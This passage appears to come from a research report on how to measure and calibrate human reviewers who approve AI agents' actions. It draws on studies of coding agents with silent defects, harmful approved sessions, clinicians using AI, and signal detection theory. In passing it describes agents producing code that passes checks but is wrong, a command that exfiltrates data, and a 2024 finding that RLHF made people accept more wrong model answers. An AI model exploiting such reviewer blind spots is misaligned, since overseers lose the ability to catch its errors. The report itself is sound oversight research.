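| | If no rejection was right | In fact | If every rejection was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 0 of 20 | 80 of 100 | 120 of 140 |
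| Catch rate | 0% | 80% | 86% |
| Share of all decisions right | 86% | 94% | 98% |
| Overconfidence gap | 13 points | 5 points | 1 point |

The same record could therefore come from a reviewer whose rejections all block useful work or from one whose rejections never do. Also, if half of the harmful actions that B approved stay hidden, B would appear to be right on 98.9% of approvals, almost exactly the 99% that B stated, when the true figure is 97.7%.

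An analyst can use similar approved actions to estimate how rejected ones would have turned out only if the reviewer had no relevant information missing from the log, such as that a colleague was still using the files. For decisions of this kind, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can derive only a range for an algorithm's performance, as in the table above, and needs further assumptions to get a single figure. There may also be no similar approved actions. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that cases which people find very easy to reject never enter the data.

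Comparing reviewers can partly show whether their rejections were right. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, called contraction, uses the outcomes of cases that lenient decision-makers approved but stricter ones would have refused. Suppose an organisation randomly assigns 1,000 actions to A, who approves everything, and another 1,000 to B. If 100 of A's actions cause harm, B's queue probably held about 100 harmful actions too. If B approved 20 harmful actions, B must have stopped about 80. To get this estimate, the organisation has to let all 100 harmful actions in A's queue run.

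A less drastic comparison can still show how two groups differ in overconfidence. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that a randomised trial of two human review processes can establish the difference between their error rates, but not either rate alone. For example, a second group might use a new approval screen and approve 900 of 1,000 randomly assigned actions, 30 of them harmful. It would have let through 10 more harmful actions than B, and so caught 10 fewer. It would also have made 20 fewer rejections in total, so it would have wrongly rejected 10 fewer acceptable actions. The two groups would therefore be right equally often. If the new group stated 95% confidence on average and B stated 99%, the new group's overconfidence gap would be four points smaller, though the size of each gap would be unknown. With only 1,000 actions each, chance could easily produce differences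 this small, so a real trial would need many more.

To score an individual reviewer, an organisation needs some substitute for the missing outcomes. Four are in common use:

| Substitute | What settles the right answer | Can it show false rejections? | Can it show approved harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert re-review | A specialist's judgement | Yes | Yes, but a random sample will contain few |
| Agreement among reviewers | The majority | Yes | Not if the action misleads most people |
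| Later reversal | A colleague who happens to look again | Seldom, since a rejected action leaves nothing to undo | Only if somebody looks |
| Seeded tests | Whoever wrote the test | Only if some test items are acceptable | Yes, for the kinds of harm in the tests |

### Expert re-review

An expert can judge rejected actions as well as approved ones. Content platforms audit a sample of their moderators' decisions in this way. The expert should not know what the first reviewer decided, and the sample should over-represent the informative cases. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) followed both practices when testing software that decides which home-care workers to contact. A small AI model had been trained to copy a larger one, and the two disagreed on 77 of 880 cases. A professional scheduler judged all 77 without knowing which model had given which answer, plus 115 cases on which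 the models agreed. The researchers then weighted the results so that each type of case counted in proportion to its real frequency.

Leaving out the weights can distort the result badly. If an expert rechecks 60 of B's 120 rejections and 88 of the 880 approvals, B will be right on about 126 of the 148 rechecked decisions, or 85%. Counting each rechecked rejection twice and each rechecked approval ten times brings the figure back to 94%.

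The choice of expert matters too. The rate of wrongful approvals for the small model appeared unchanged when scored against the larger model's decisions, but when scored against the scheduler's, the small model approved 27% of the workers it should have rejected, compared with 20% for the larger one. According to the paper, however, people generally contact fewer workers than language models do, even when all the workers are suitable. Some of those "wrongful" approvals may therefore reflect the scheduler's greater readiness to reject people.

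Random mistakes by the expert who checks the decisions make well-calibrated reviewers look overconfident. Suppose a reviewer says "98% sure" and is right 98% of the time, and the expert misjudges 5% of cases regardless of what the reviewer did. The two will agree on only about 93% of cases, so a perfectly calibrated reviewer will appear overconfident by about five percentage points. The expert's real error rate could easily be 5% or higher, since clinicians who assess whether their colleagues were right to override drug alerts often agree only weakly with one another.

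AI models can recheck far more decisions than experts can. Anthropic had a model grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. This figure is a poor estimate of the rate among ordinary approvals, because all the sessions came from users who had agreed to such use of their data and a safety system had already flagged the sessions as suspicious. Still, the results confirm that re-review can find harms that a person let through.

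### Agreement among reviewers

Asking several reviewers to judge the same action costs less than hiring an expert, but high agreement may be weak evidence that they are right. Two people who each approve 97% of prompts at random will agree about 94% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, agreement on company policy rose from 65% to 74%, but kappa was still only 0.31 because both people had begun to answer "compliant" more often.

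The majority can be wrong even when reviewers agree well above chance. Players of the browser game most often missed `npm run analyze`, which runs a script stored in the project. About 65% of players approved it, although the agent's log, displayed above the prompt, showed that the script would send data to an outside server. Scoring by majority vote would have counted the command as acceptable and the players who rejected it as wrong.

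A reviewer can also match the majority without noticing what matters. Pochampally wrote a three-part rule that looks for certain words, such as those suggesting risk. It agreed with the students' majority more often than eight of the ten AI models tested did. But its answer changed in only nine of the 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important respect, such as whether a deletion was permanent. Pochampally devised the rule after seeing the scenarios, to show that this could happen.

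For disputed actions, an organisation can score a reviewer's confidence against the split of expert opinion instead of a single right answer. If two of three experts would approve an action, a reviewer who puts the chance of approval at 67% scores better than one who says 99%. Pochampally scored AI models this way, using the Brier score. Applied to people, the method measures how well reviewers predict a panel's opinion, which is useful where the dispute is about permission or policy. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), for example, people agreed with the benchmark's preferred action in 88% of cases, and most of the disagreements were about whether an agent may act on an unconfirmed assumption if it tells the user it is doing so.

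### Later reversal by another reviewer

Colleagues sometimes undo a decision in the course of their work, which gives an organisation a record of overturned decisions without extra work. Sinha and Pandey used such a record in their study of bookkeepers, counting a correction as right if no colleague later overturned it. The bookkeepers confirmed the AI model's choice in 71% of reviews and corrected it in 29%.

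The researchers analysed pairs of one bookkeeper and one client business, because a bookkeeper may know some clients' accounts better than others. They took the pairs in which the bookkeeper rarely reversed their own decisions and split them into two groups. The "expert" group contained the 1,211 pairs with a survival rate of at least 85%. The "overconfident" group contained the other 577, whose survival rate averaged 5.2%, and had the higher behavioural score. The same bookkeeper could appear in both groups.

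The result is less surprising given how the score is calculated. Review time counts for 40%, rarely reversing oneself for 30%, and consistency for 30%. Consistency means making the same choice many times in a row, and an average run of five earns full marks. Someone who confirmed 90% of entries at random would have an average run of 5.6, so the score seems to reward people who nearly always confirm, whether or not they are fast. The paper suggests that the overconfident group scored well because they did not stop to think, but an average review time of 30 to 300 seconds earns the best mark for time, and an average below ten seconds earns only half marks.

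The 5.2% figure also rests on few corrections. About 98% to 99% of corrections across the whole service survived, which suggests that the 577 pairs made at most about 2% of them, or roughly five per pair. A pair needed at least 20 reviews to enter the analysis but no minimum number of corrections, so a pair with a single correction that a colleague overturned would have a survival rate of zero. A survival rate near zero also does not necessarily mean bad judgement, because a colleague who recategorised a client's accounts under a different convention would overturn nearly every correction.

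The high survival rate elsewhere is just as hard to interpret, since a correction that nobody rechecks survives by default. Sinha and Pandey acknowledge that a correction may also survive because the other reviewers share the error, but argue that shared errors can't explain such a large contrast between the groups. That argument is weaker because they had sorted the pairs by survival to begin with. Survival also stayed between 98.5% and 99.4% from a bookkeeper's first week to beyond the sixteenth. They concluded that calibration is a stable trait, but with rates so close to 100%, the data could hardly have shown any improvement.

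Survival gives no information about the roughly 385,000 confirmations, the decisions most like approving an agent's action. The data also include no stated confidence, so they support only the narrow conclusion that an organisation should not use this behavioural score to decide whose corrections to trust.

The study's second result has a similar weakness. The researchers trained a program to predict which entries bookkeepers would confirm, then picked out the 20% it rated least likely. Bookkeepers had corrected 92.5% of these, and the paper calls them genuine errors. But the only evidence of error is that a bookkeeper changed the entries, so the program may have learned the bookkeepers' mistakes along with the model's.

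Checking whether a decision was later reversed suits bookkeeping because an entry stays in the accounts, where somebody can find and change it. With AI agents, the best available sign that a reviewer was wrong to reject a command may be that the user later runs it by hand.

### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, the correct decision is known in advance. Someone writes a clearly harmful or clearly acceptable action and places it among the reviewer's ordinary work, as Anthropic did once per session with 1,053 paid testers. The program displays the action but never runs it.

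Airports have long tested baggage screeners with *threat image projection*, which adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the object was a test. The system also records the share of test objects that each screener finds. Under European Union rules, screeners who fall below a set minimum must retrain.

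Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of results from one European airport, covering about 1.2 million test images and 728 screeners. They compared these results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose hit rate on the projected images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. This is good evidence that test items can identify the stronger reviewers. However, screeners found a larger share of the projected objects than of the real ones, so a 90% score does not mean a screener would find 90% of real weapons.

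One reason is that some test images look artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them. The screeners judged that 34% showed either a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for objects projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those in bags. Screeners may learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. In agent review, an invented server name or a command unrelated to the current job could similarly reveal a test. Repeating test images can also make the results hard to interpret. Hit rates at Buser and colleagues' airport rose over the four years, and the researchers could not tell whether screeners had improved or had learned to recognize the images.

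Test items also change the work they are supposed to measure. In a queue of 1,000 actions with 10 harmful ones, adding 30 harmful tests raises the base rate from 1% to 3.9%. Airports want the higher rate because people miss more threats when threats are rare, but the measured catch rate may then be higher than it would be without the tests. Instant feedback can also mislead. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who is told that an image contains no test object may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe.

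Measuring calibration requires acceptable test items as well as harmful ones, because if every item is harmful, every approval is wrong, whatever confidence the reviewer stated. The organisation must also adjust the score for the proportion of harmful items in the test. Suppose half of B's test items are harmful and B judges all the items exactly as in the ordinary queue, catching 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly rejecting 4.4% of the acceptable ones. Only 83% of B's approvals would be right, so B, who states 99% confidence, would look 16 points overconfident on approvals. In the ordinary queue, the gap is 1.3 points. The adjustment requires an estimate of the proportion of harmful actions in the ordinary queue, which usually has to come from expert re-review.

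### How many cases a score needs

The usual formula for the number of harmful items needed to estimate a catch rate is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Here p is the expected catch rate, m is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. For a catch rate near 50%, measured to within 10 percentage points, n is 96. Narrowing the margin to 5 points raises n to 384.

If 1% of flagged actions are harmful, a reviewer will see 96 harmful actions in about 9,600 ordinary reviews. At 100 reviews a day, that would take 96 working days, and someone would still have to work out which 96 were harmful. A reviewer who catches half of them leaves 48 among more than 9,000 approvals, so an expert who rechecks a random 500 approvals can expect to find only two or three harmful actions. If harmful test actions made up 2.9% of the queue, the target rate at the airport Buser and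 colleagues studied, the reviewer would see 96 of them in about 3,300 reviews.

Checking a reviewer's calibration at high confidence takes even more data. An organisation needs about 1,500 of the reviewer's "99% sure" approvals with known answers to check, to within half a percentage point, whether they are right 99% of the time.

Comparing one reviewer with another also takes many test cases. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 test images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average, and reaching 0.9 took 481. The number of images needed grew as screeners improved and their scores bunched together near the top. By the last six months, a reliability of 0.9 would have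 required 728 images, more than any screener had seen.

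## Whether reviewers' confidence tracks their correctness

When researchers plant the errors themselves, they know every right answer and can compare people's confidence with their correctness, which nobody could do with the bookkeeping records. Dissanayake and colleagues ran the most direct experiment of this kind with AI agents, a laboratory study that followed their interviews. In it, 36 participants with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent.

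### Silent defects in an agent's code

In two of the six tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code failed the supplied checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the last two, the code had a *silent defect*: it was wrong but passed the checks. Participants were told that passing did not guarantee correctness. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent. Once the checks passed and they were satisfied, they submitted the work, then rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that it met every requirement and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions.

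Handing over the work is much like approving it, except that these participants could repair bad code as well as refuse it. They fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable outcome. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence 4 or 5.

| Silent-defect tasks | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defects fixed | 10 of 36 | 18 of 35 |
| Mean confidence when fixed | 4.30 | 4.22 |
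| Mean confidence when missed | 4.12 | 3.94 |
| Mean confidence overall | 4.17 | 4.09 |

Confidence was only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher on the defects that people fixed, so it was a poor way to tell good work from bad. The study provides less evidence about calibration, because a rating of 4 out of 5 has no fixed meaning as a probability and silent defects made up only a third of the tasks. If all the other solutions were correct, participants got 171 of 214 right (80%), so a rating of 4 out of 5 for every task could have been about right on average.

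Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had turned out. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, while their mean confidence fell slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. Dissanayake and colleagues found no evidence that calibration had improved. The gap between confidence and success may still have narrowed on these tasks, since participants succeeded more often at about the same level of confidence. One participant said that an unexpected failure in the first round had led to more thorough checking in the second, which would be some reason to stay as confident as before. Practice may also have helped. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, but the improvement remained after the researchers adjusted for which task each participant had.

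A visible failure seems to have made people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

Ratings of thoroughness tracked correctness better than ratings of confidence did. Thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 for fixed defects and 3.49 for missed ones. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. The ratings were informative mainly for comparing the same person's work on different defects, because people who gave higher ratings overall did not check more overall.

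Participants also spent longer on the silent-defect tasks they got right (10.8 minutes) than on those they got wrong (5.8 minutes). Part of that difference must be time spent repairing the fault after finding it. Finding a fault could also make participants feel more thorough in hindsight. So neither the time they spent nor how thorough they felt shows that an organisation could predict a miss before the reviewer decides.

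Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but the less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident. The beginner group had only six members and the advanced group seven, but the pattern matters because agents can write code that their users could not have written and may not be able to judge.

### Accepting or rejecting without repair

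*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) used a task closer to pure approval. An assertion is a line of code that tests whether a program's result is right and raises an error if it is not. The researchers showed 86 Python programmers up to ten short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct. Half the assertions were wrong.

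The programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and rejected 49.0% of the incorrect ones. If half the assertions were correct, about 59% of their approvals and 65% of their rejections would be right. Their mean confidence stayed between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they judged it correctly.

One function returned the numbers that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. About 92% of the programmers shown a correct assertion about it accepted the assertion, but only 10% of those shown an incorrect one noticed the fault. The incorrect assertion looked plausible and failed only when a number occurred twice in the first list.

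Decision times are easier to compare in this study because nobody had to repair anything. Programmers took 123 seconds on average to reject an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake. On correct assertions, right and wrong answers took about the same time. A quick approval is therefore weak evidence of a mistake, since most quickly approved actions in an ordinary queue are acceptable.

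The title calls the programmers overconfident. They were right about 61% of the time, so that is accurate if 4 out of 5 means 80% sure, but the scale did not define its points that way. The firmer finding is again poor discrimination. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the study cannot show how often people would miss current models' mistakes. Unlike Dissanayake and colleagues, Kaufman and Murali found no sign that more experienced programmers judged more accurately.

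### People's estimates of their own work with AI

Researchers can measure overconfidence more directly by asking people how many questions they got right. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had people answer 20 logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test with help from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. In their first experiment, 246 people got 13.0 right on average and thought they had got 16.5. The second experiment promised a bonus for accurate estimates and added a group who worked without AI:

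| | With AI (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Mean estimate of own score | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Mean confidence in right answers (0 to 100) | 86 | 78 |
| Mean confidence in wrong answers (0 to 100) | 83 | 73 |
| AUROC2 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Both groups overestimated their success by about 19 percentage points. This gap is a real failure of calibration because the estimates and the scores are in the same units. Discrimination was weak but above the 0.5 expected by chance.

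In the second experiment described in Aalto University's announcement, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, people without AI overestimated their performance by just as much as people with it, so the heading overstates this result. AI raised scores and self-estimates by similar amounts, and people were about as able as before to tell which of their answers were wrong. The first experiment had seemed to show that AI doubled the bias, but it compared its participants with 3,543 people from an earlier study by other researchers.

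Participants' estimates may have come largely from their opinion of the AI. After the first experiment, they guessed that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 of the questions, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 attempts. If the model had solved 17, the same people would have looked well calibrated without knowing any more about which answers were wrong. When an organisation upgrades its agent, its reviewers' overconfidence could disappear for the same reason.

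In both experiments, people who gave higher ratings to their own technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, with correlations of about 0.2. In the second experiment, their confidence was also a slightly poorer guide to which of their answers were correct. People may misjudge their knowledge of AI as well as their scores.

People who use AI sometimes underestimate their own performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants underestimated how many of six test questions they had solved. The average shortfall was 0.93 questions in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with AI alone, but the differences among the study's five groups were not statistically significant. AUROC2, which measures how well confidence distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it, and this difference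 was not significant either. The AUROC2 comparison is imprecise because each person contributed at most six answers and the researchers had to exclude everyone who got all of them right or all of them wrong.

Neither experiment found that AI makes people's confidence worse at distinguishing their correct answers from their incorrect ones. But participants in both experiments produced their own answers, and a reviewer who approves an agent's finished action has less of their own reasoning to judge.

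### Clinicians' confidence and accuracy

Doctors' confidence can stay fairly high even when their accuracy drops sharply. In an experiment, 118 American internists each diagnosed two easier and two harder written cases, with the findings revealed in stages. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their mean confidence was 7.2 out of 10 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones. Higher confidence was associated with fewer requests for further tests.

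A confidence rating of 6.4 out of 10 may not mean exactly 64%, but it is hard to reconcile with being right one time in 17, so the result is good evidence of poor calibration on hard cases. It does not show that confidence carried no information, since confidence was lower on the harder cases. The study used only four cases, and the exact size of the mismatch depends on which ones the researchers chose.

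*The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with medical residents, compared each resident's average confidence with their average accuracy. One explained only 3% of the variation in the other, so an organisation could not have used confidence to pick out the better residents. This comparison is little help in judging whether each resident was more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. But the residents did find the cases they got right less complex, and put less effort into them, which suggests that they had some sense of where they might be wrong.

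*Frequency and predictors of unspecific medical diagnoses in the emergency department* cites four earlier studies that did find a link between doctors' confidence in a case and the accuracy of the diagnosis. Doctors' confidence thus seems to be of some use in judging single cases, but a poor guide to how often they will be right overall.

AI help tends to make clinicians more confident, and sometimes a gain in accuracy justifies the added confidence. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial in which 34 students worked with a language model and 34 without one. Students with the model included the correct diagnosis among their top five suggestions 91% of the time, compared with 47% for the others. Their confidence averaged 7.0, compared with 6.1.

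In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians' confidence did not track whether a support system's suggestion was right. They made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the system suggested it, and 40.0% of the time when the system suggested a wrong one. They were somewhat more confident with the system than without it. The paper calls this difference significant, although its p-value of 0.058 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

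Wrong advice can reduce accuracy much further. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. If a reader's confidence doesn't fall too, even one who is reasonably calibrated overall will be far too confident when the AI is wrong.

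Confidence can also change when the decision does not. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, had ten radiology residents read 112 mammography examinations and reread them four weeks later with an AI's output. The residents changed their classification of a breast in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%. In about 15% of readings, they changed only their confidence. Overall, confidence rose more often than it fell. Sensitivity, measured against expert consensus, improved from 72.0% to 82.3%, so some of the added confidence may have been justified. But the residents could see their first answers, and no group did a second reading without AI, so rereading alone might have made them more confident.

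Experts can trust their own judgment too much. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that expert endoscopists remained more confident than non-experts whether or not the AI was accurate. Overall, examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. A reviewer of AI actions would make a similar error by confidently rejecting an acceptable action.

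### When the AI displays its own confidence

An AI's stated confidence can affect how sure people feel about their own judgement. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asked 270 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age and occupation. Participants judged 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI and then 40 more alone. In the middle stage, they gave their own answer and confidence on each case before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time and stated 80.4% confidence on average.

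Participants' average confidence moved toward the AI's in the second stage and stayed closer to it in the third, after the AI was removed. Their accuracy without the AI was about 64% and did not change. During the second stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving further toward the AI's confidence would make their calibration worse. An AI that is well calibrated about its own answers can therefore make people less well calibrated about theirs.

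The experiment also measured how confident people were after receiving the AI's advice. Their average confidence was 3.3 percentage points from the AI's average confidence when their final answer agreed with the AI's, and 6.8 points from it when they disagreed. Approving an action is a form of agreement, so a reviewer who sees an agent's confidence may partly repeat it, in which case the organisation would be counting one opinion twice.

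Before the AI was introduced, more confident participants were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.17 across participants. In the later stages, the correlation was not significant. No participants completed all three stages without an AI, so some of this change could have happened without one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that most participants started out less confident than the AI, which makes it hard to tell a general rise in confidence from a shift toward the AI's confidence.

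Participants' confidence moved toward the AI's less when they learned after each case whether they had been right. With this feedback, their confidence in the last stage was not significantly closer to the AI's than at the start, whereas without it, it was.

Feedback can also teach people to correct for an AI that misstates its confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI's answers were right, and the AI's stated confidence was the only useful cue. Participants who saw an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten of 50 trials but only 19% in the last ten. Another group saw an AI that was more often right when it stated lower confidence, and 44% of them never learned to use that cue.

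Participants learned the outcome within seconds on every trial, and the AI was wrong half the time. Reviewers of agent actions seldom get such quick feedback or see so many errors. They are closer to the participants in Li and colleagues' study who got no feedback, and whose confidence stayed near the AI's after the AI was removed. The AI's displayed confidence also affects people when it is too low. In the blood-cell experiment, people who saw an AI's probabilities became better calibrated, even though those probabilities were overly cautious.

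### Fluent output and checks that could not fail

A common explanation for misplaced confidence is that people take polished output as a sign of good work. Difficulty is normally a signal to slow down, and according to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), quick, fluent AI answers remove some of that signal. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that assured language makes people more likely to accept AI answers, but found no clinical study that tested this directly.

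In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that training a language model on human ratings led people to accept more of its wrong answers, even though the model had not become better at the tasks. The 2026 programming experiments show how confident people can be when they make such mistakes, but they did not compare fluent output with clumsy output, so they cannot show that fluency was the cause.

Better evidence supports a second explanation, that people run checks that could not have revealed the fault. Dissanayake and colleagues traced participants' actions in the 71 silent-defect tasks. In 65, participants went beyond the compulsory checks. In 23, the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In 40, participants examined a risk that the task itself raised, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect.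 They misread that evidence in five cases and recognised the defect in the other 30, fixing it in 26.

In the billing task, for example, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's total but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, and neither would a sensible test of a cancelled charge. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should then be zero.

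In this experiment, about half of the programs that passed the supplied checks at first contained a silent defect. If a further check gives the same result with or without the defect, passing it leaves the chance of a defect at 50%. If a check would expose the defect 80% of the time and never fails correct code, passing it lowers the chance to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. Both checks feel like verification, but a reviewer who becomes equally confident after either will be overconfident after the first.

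This also helps explain why success improved in the second round while confidence did not. Participants did extra checks about equally often in both rounds, in 92% of tasks in the first and 91% in the second, but they seem to have got better at checking. The share in which these checks produced revealing evidence rose from 42% to 57%, although this increase could be due to chance, and the share in which people recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%.

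### The hard-easy effect

The *hard-easy effect* is a tendency to be overconfident on hard tasks and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones. It can arise because people adjust their confidence too little for difficulty. In one study, internists' confidence was 0.8 points out of 10 lower on harder cases than on easier ones, while their accuracy was almost 50 percentage points lower.

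Part of the effect can be a statistical artefact. A reviewer might have an 80% chance of being right on every decision and always say "80% sure". If an analyst divides 1,000 of these decisions into 50 batches of 20, a few batches will contain only 13 right decisions by chance, and a few will contain 19. If the analyst then calls the low-scoring batches "hard" and the high-scoring ones "easy", the reviewer will look 15 points overconfident on hard work and 15 points underconfident on easy work, even though all the batches were equally difficult and the reviewer was perfectly calibrated.

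Using separate data to decide which cases are hard avoids this problem. The study of internists used cases whose difficulty earlier work had already established, so chance in how the cases were sorted cannot explain its result.

The confidence scale can create a similar pattern. Li and colleagues' participants could not report confidence below 51%, because anyone less sure than that should have picked the other answer. On questions so hard that people can only guess, they will be right about half the time, so any rating above the minimum counts as overconfidence. On questions that everyone gets right, any rating below 100% counts as underconfidence. Careless or random use of the slider would therefore produce a hard-easy effect even in people with no bias.

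Researchers dispute the related Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the lowest scorers overestimate themselves most, on similar grounds. Someone who scores low through bad luck will appear to have overestimated themselves. Fernandes and colleagues tried to separate this noise from bias with a statistical model of each person's skill and self-estimate. In their second experiment, the model showed the Dunning-Kruger pattern among people without AI but no clear sign of it among people with AI. A simple comparison still showed the lowest-scoring quarter of AI users overestimating more than the highest-scoring quarter, so the conclusion depends on trusting the model.

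Measured overconfidence also depends on how people are asked about their confidence. The two groups in that experiment overestimated their total scores equally. But their confidence in single answers, if read as a percentage, exceeded their accuracy by roughly 27 points without AI and 18 points with it. The task was harder without AI, so the hard-easy effect appears in the single-answer measure but not in the total-score measure, even though both cover the same people and questions.

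## How rare problems change the decision

In the experiments on AI-written code, between a third and a half of the work that people judged had a hidden fault. In an ordinary review queue, perhaps one action in 50 is harmful, or fewer. An equally able and careful reviewer will usually catch a smaller share of the harmful actions in that queue, and is right to review it that way if approving a harmful action is as bad as rejecting a safe one.

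### Two overlapping curves

*Signal detection theory* describes how people decide when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose x is how suspicious a flagged action looks to the reviewer, and that the values of x for acceptable actions form a bell curve centred on 0. Harmful actions look more suspicious on average, and their values form a second bell curve of the same width, further to the right. The curves overlap because some harmful actions look innocent and some acceptable ones look alarming.

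The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is d′, the reviewer's *sensitivity*. An analyst can calculate it from two familiar figures:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell harmful actions from acceptable ones at all. The people overseeing an assistant in Yan's experiment had a d′ of about 1.8 as a group, and Kaufman and Murali's programmers had about 0.6.

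The reviewer rejects an action when x is above their decision threshold. Moving the threshold changes the catch rate and the false rejection rate, but not d′.

### Where the threshold should be

Let h be the chance that an action is harmful, given everything the reviewer has seen. Let M be the cost of a miss, which means approving a harmful action, and F the cost of a false rejection. Approving has an expected cost of h × M, and rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − h) × F. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when:

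h / (1 − h) > F / M

The left side is the odds of harm after seeing the evidence. By Bayes' rule, these equal the odds beforehand, p / (1 − p), multiplied by the *likelihood ratio* L. Here p is the base rate, and L is how many times more likely the evidence is to come from a harmful action than from an acceptable one. The rule becomes:

reject when L > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)

When the two kinds of error are equally bad, this rule maximizes the share of correct decisions. For two bell curves of equal width, the best threshold is d′/2 + ln(β)/d′, where β is the right-hand side of the rule.

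For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, if half the actions are harmful and both kinds of error are equally bad, the right-hand side is 1 and the best threshold is at x = 1, midway between the centres of the two curves. The right-hand side rises to 49 if only 2% of actions are harmful, which moves the best threshold to x = 2.95, beyond the centre of the harmful curve.

| Base rate | Cost of a miss compared with a false rejection | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Misses per 1,000 actions | False rejections per 1,000 actions |
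|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 84% | 16% | 79 | 79 |
| 2% | Equal | 17% | 0.2% | 17 | 2 |
| 2% | 49 times as much | 84% | 16% | 3 | 156 |

When 2% of actions are harmful and both kinds of error are equally bad, a reviewer using the best threshold makes about 18 errors per 1,000 actions. A reviewer who stays at the midpoint makes 159, and one who approves everything makes 20. The most accurate reviewer catches only three of the 20 harmful actions and is hard to distinguish from one who approves everything, so a low catch rate doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewer was inattentive.

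If missing a harmful action is 49 times as bad as rejecting an acceptable one, the threshold returns to the midpoint. The reviewer then catches 17 of the 20 harmful actions, but also rejects about nine acceptable actions for each harmful one caught.

A reviewer who thinks in probabilities can use a simpler rule and reject when h, the chance of harm, is above F / (F + M). This threshold is 50% when a wrong rejection and a miss are equally bad, and 2% when a miss is 49 times as bad. The formula doesn't include the base rate because a calibrated reviewer has already used it to estimate h. Evidence that is 19 times likelier to come from a harmful action justifies 95% confidence of harm in a queue where half the actions are harmful, but only 28% in a queue where 2% are. A reviewer who moves from the first queue to the second and keeps assigning the same confidence to the same evidence will be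 badly overconfident about rejections.

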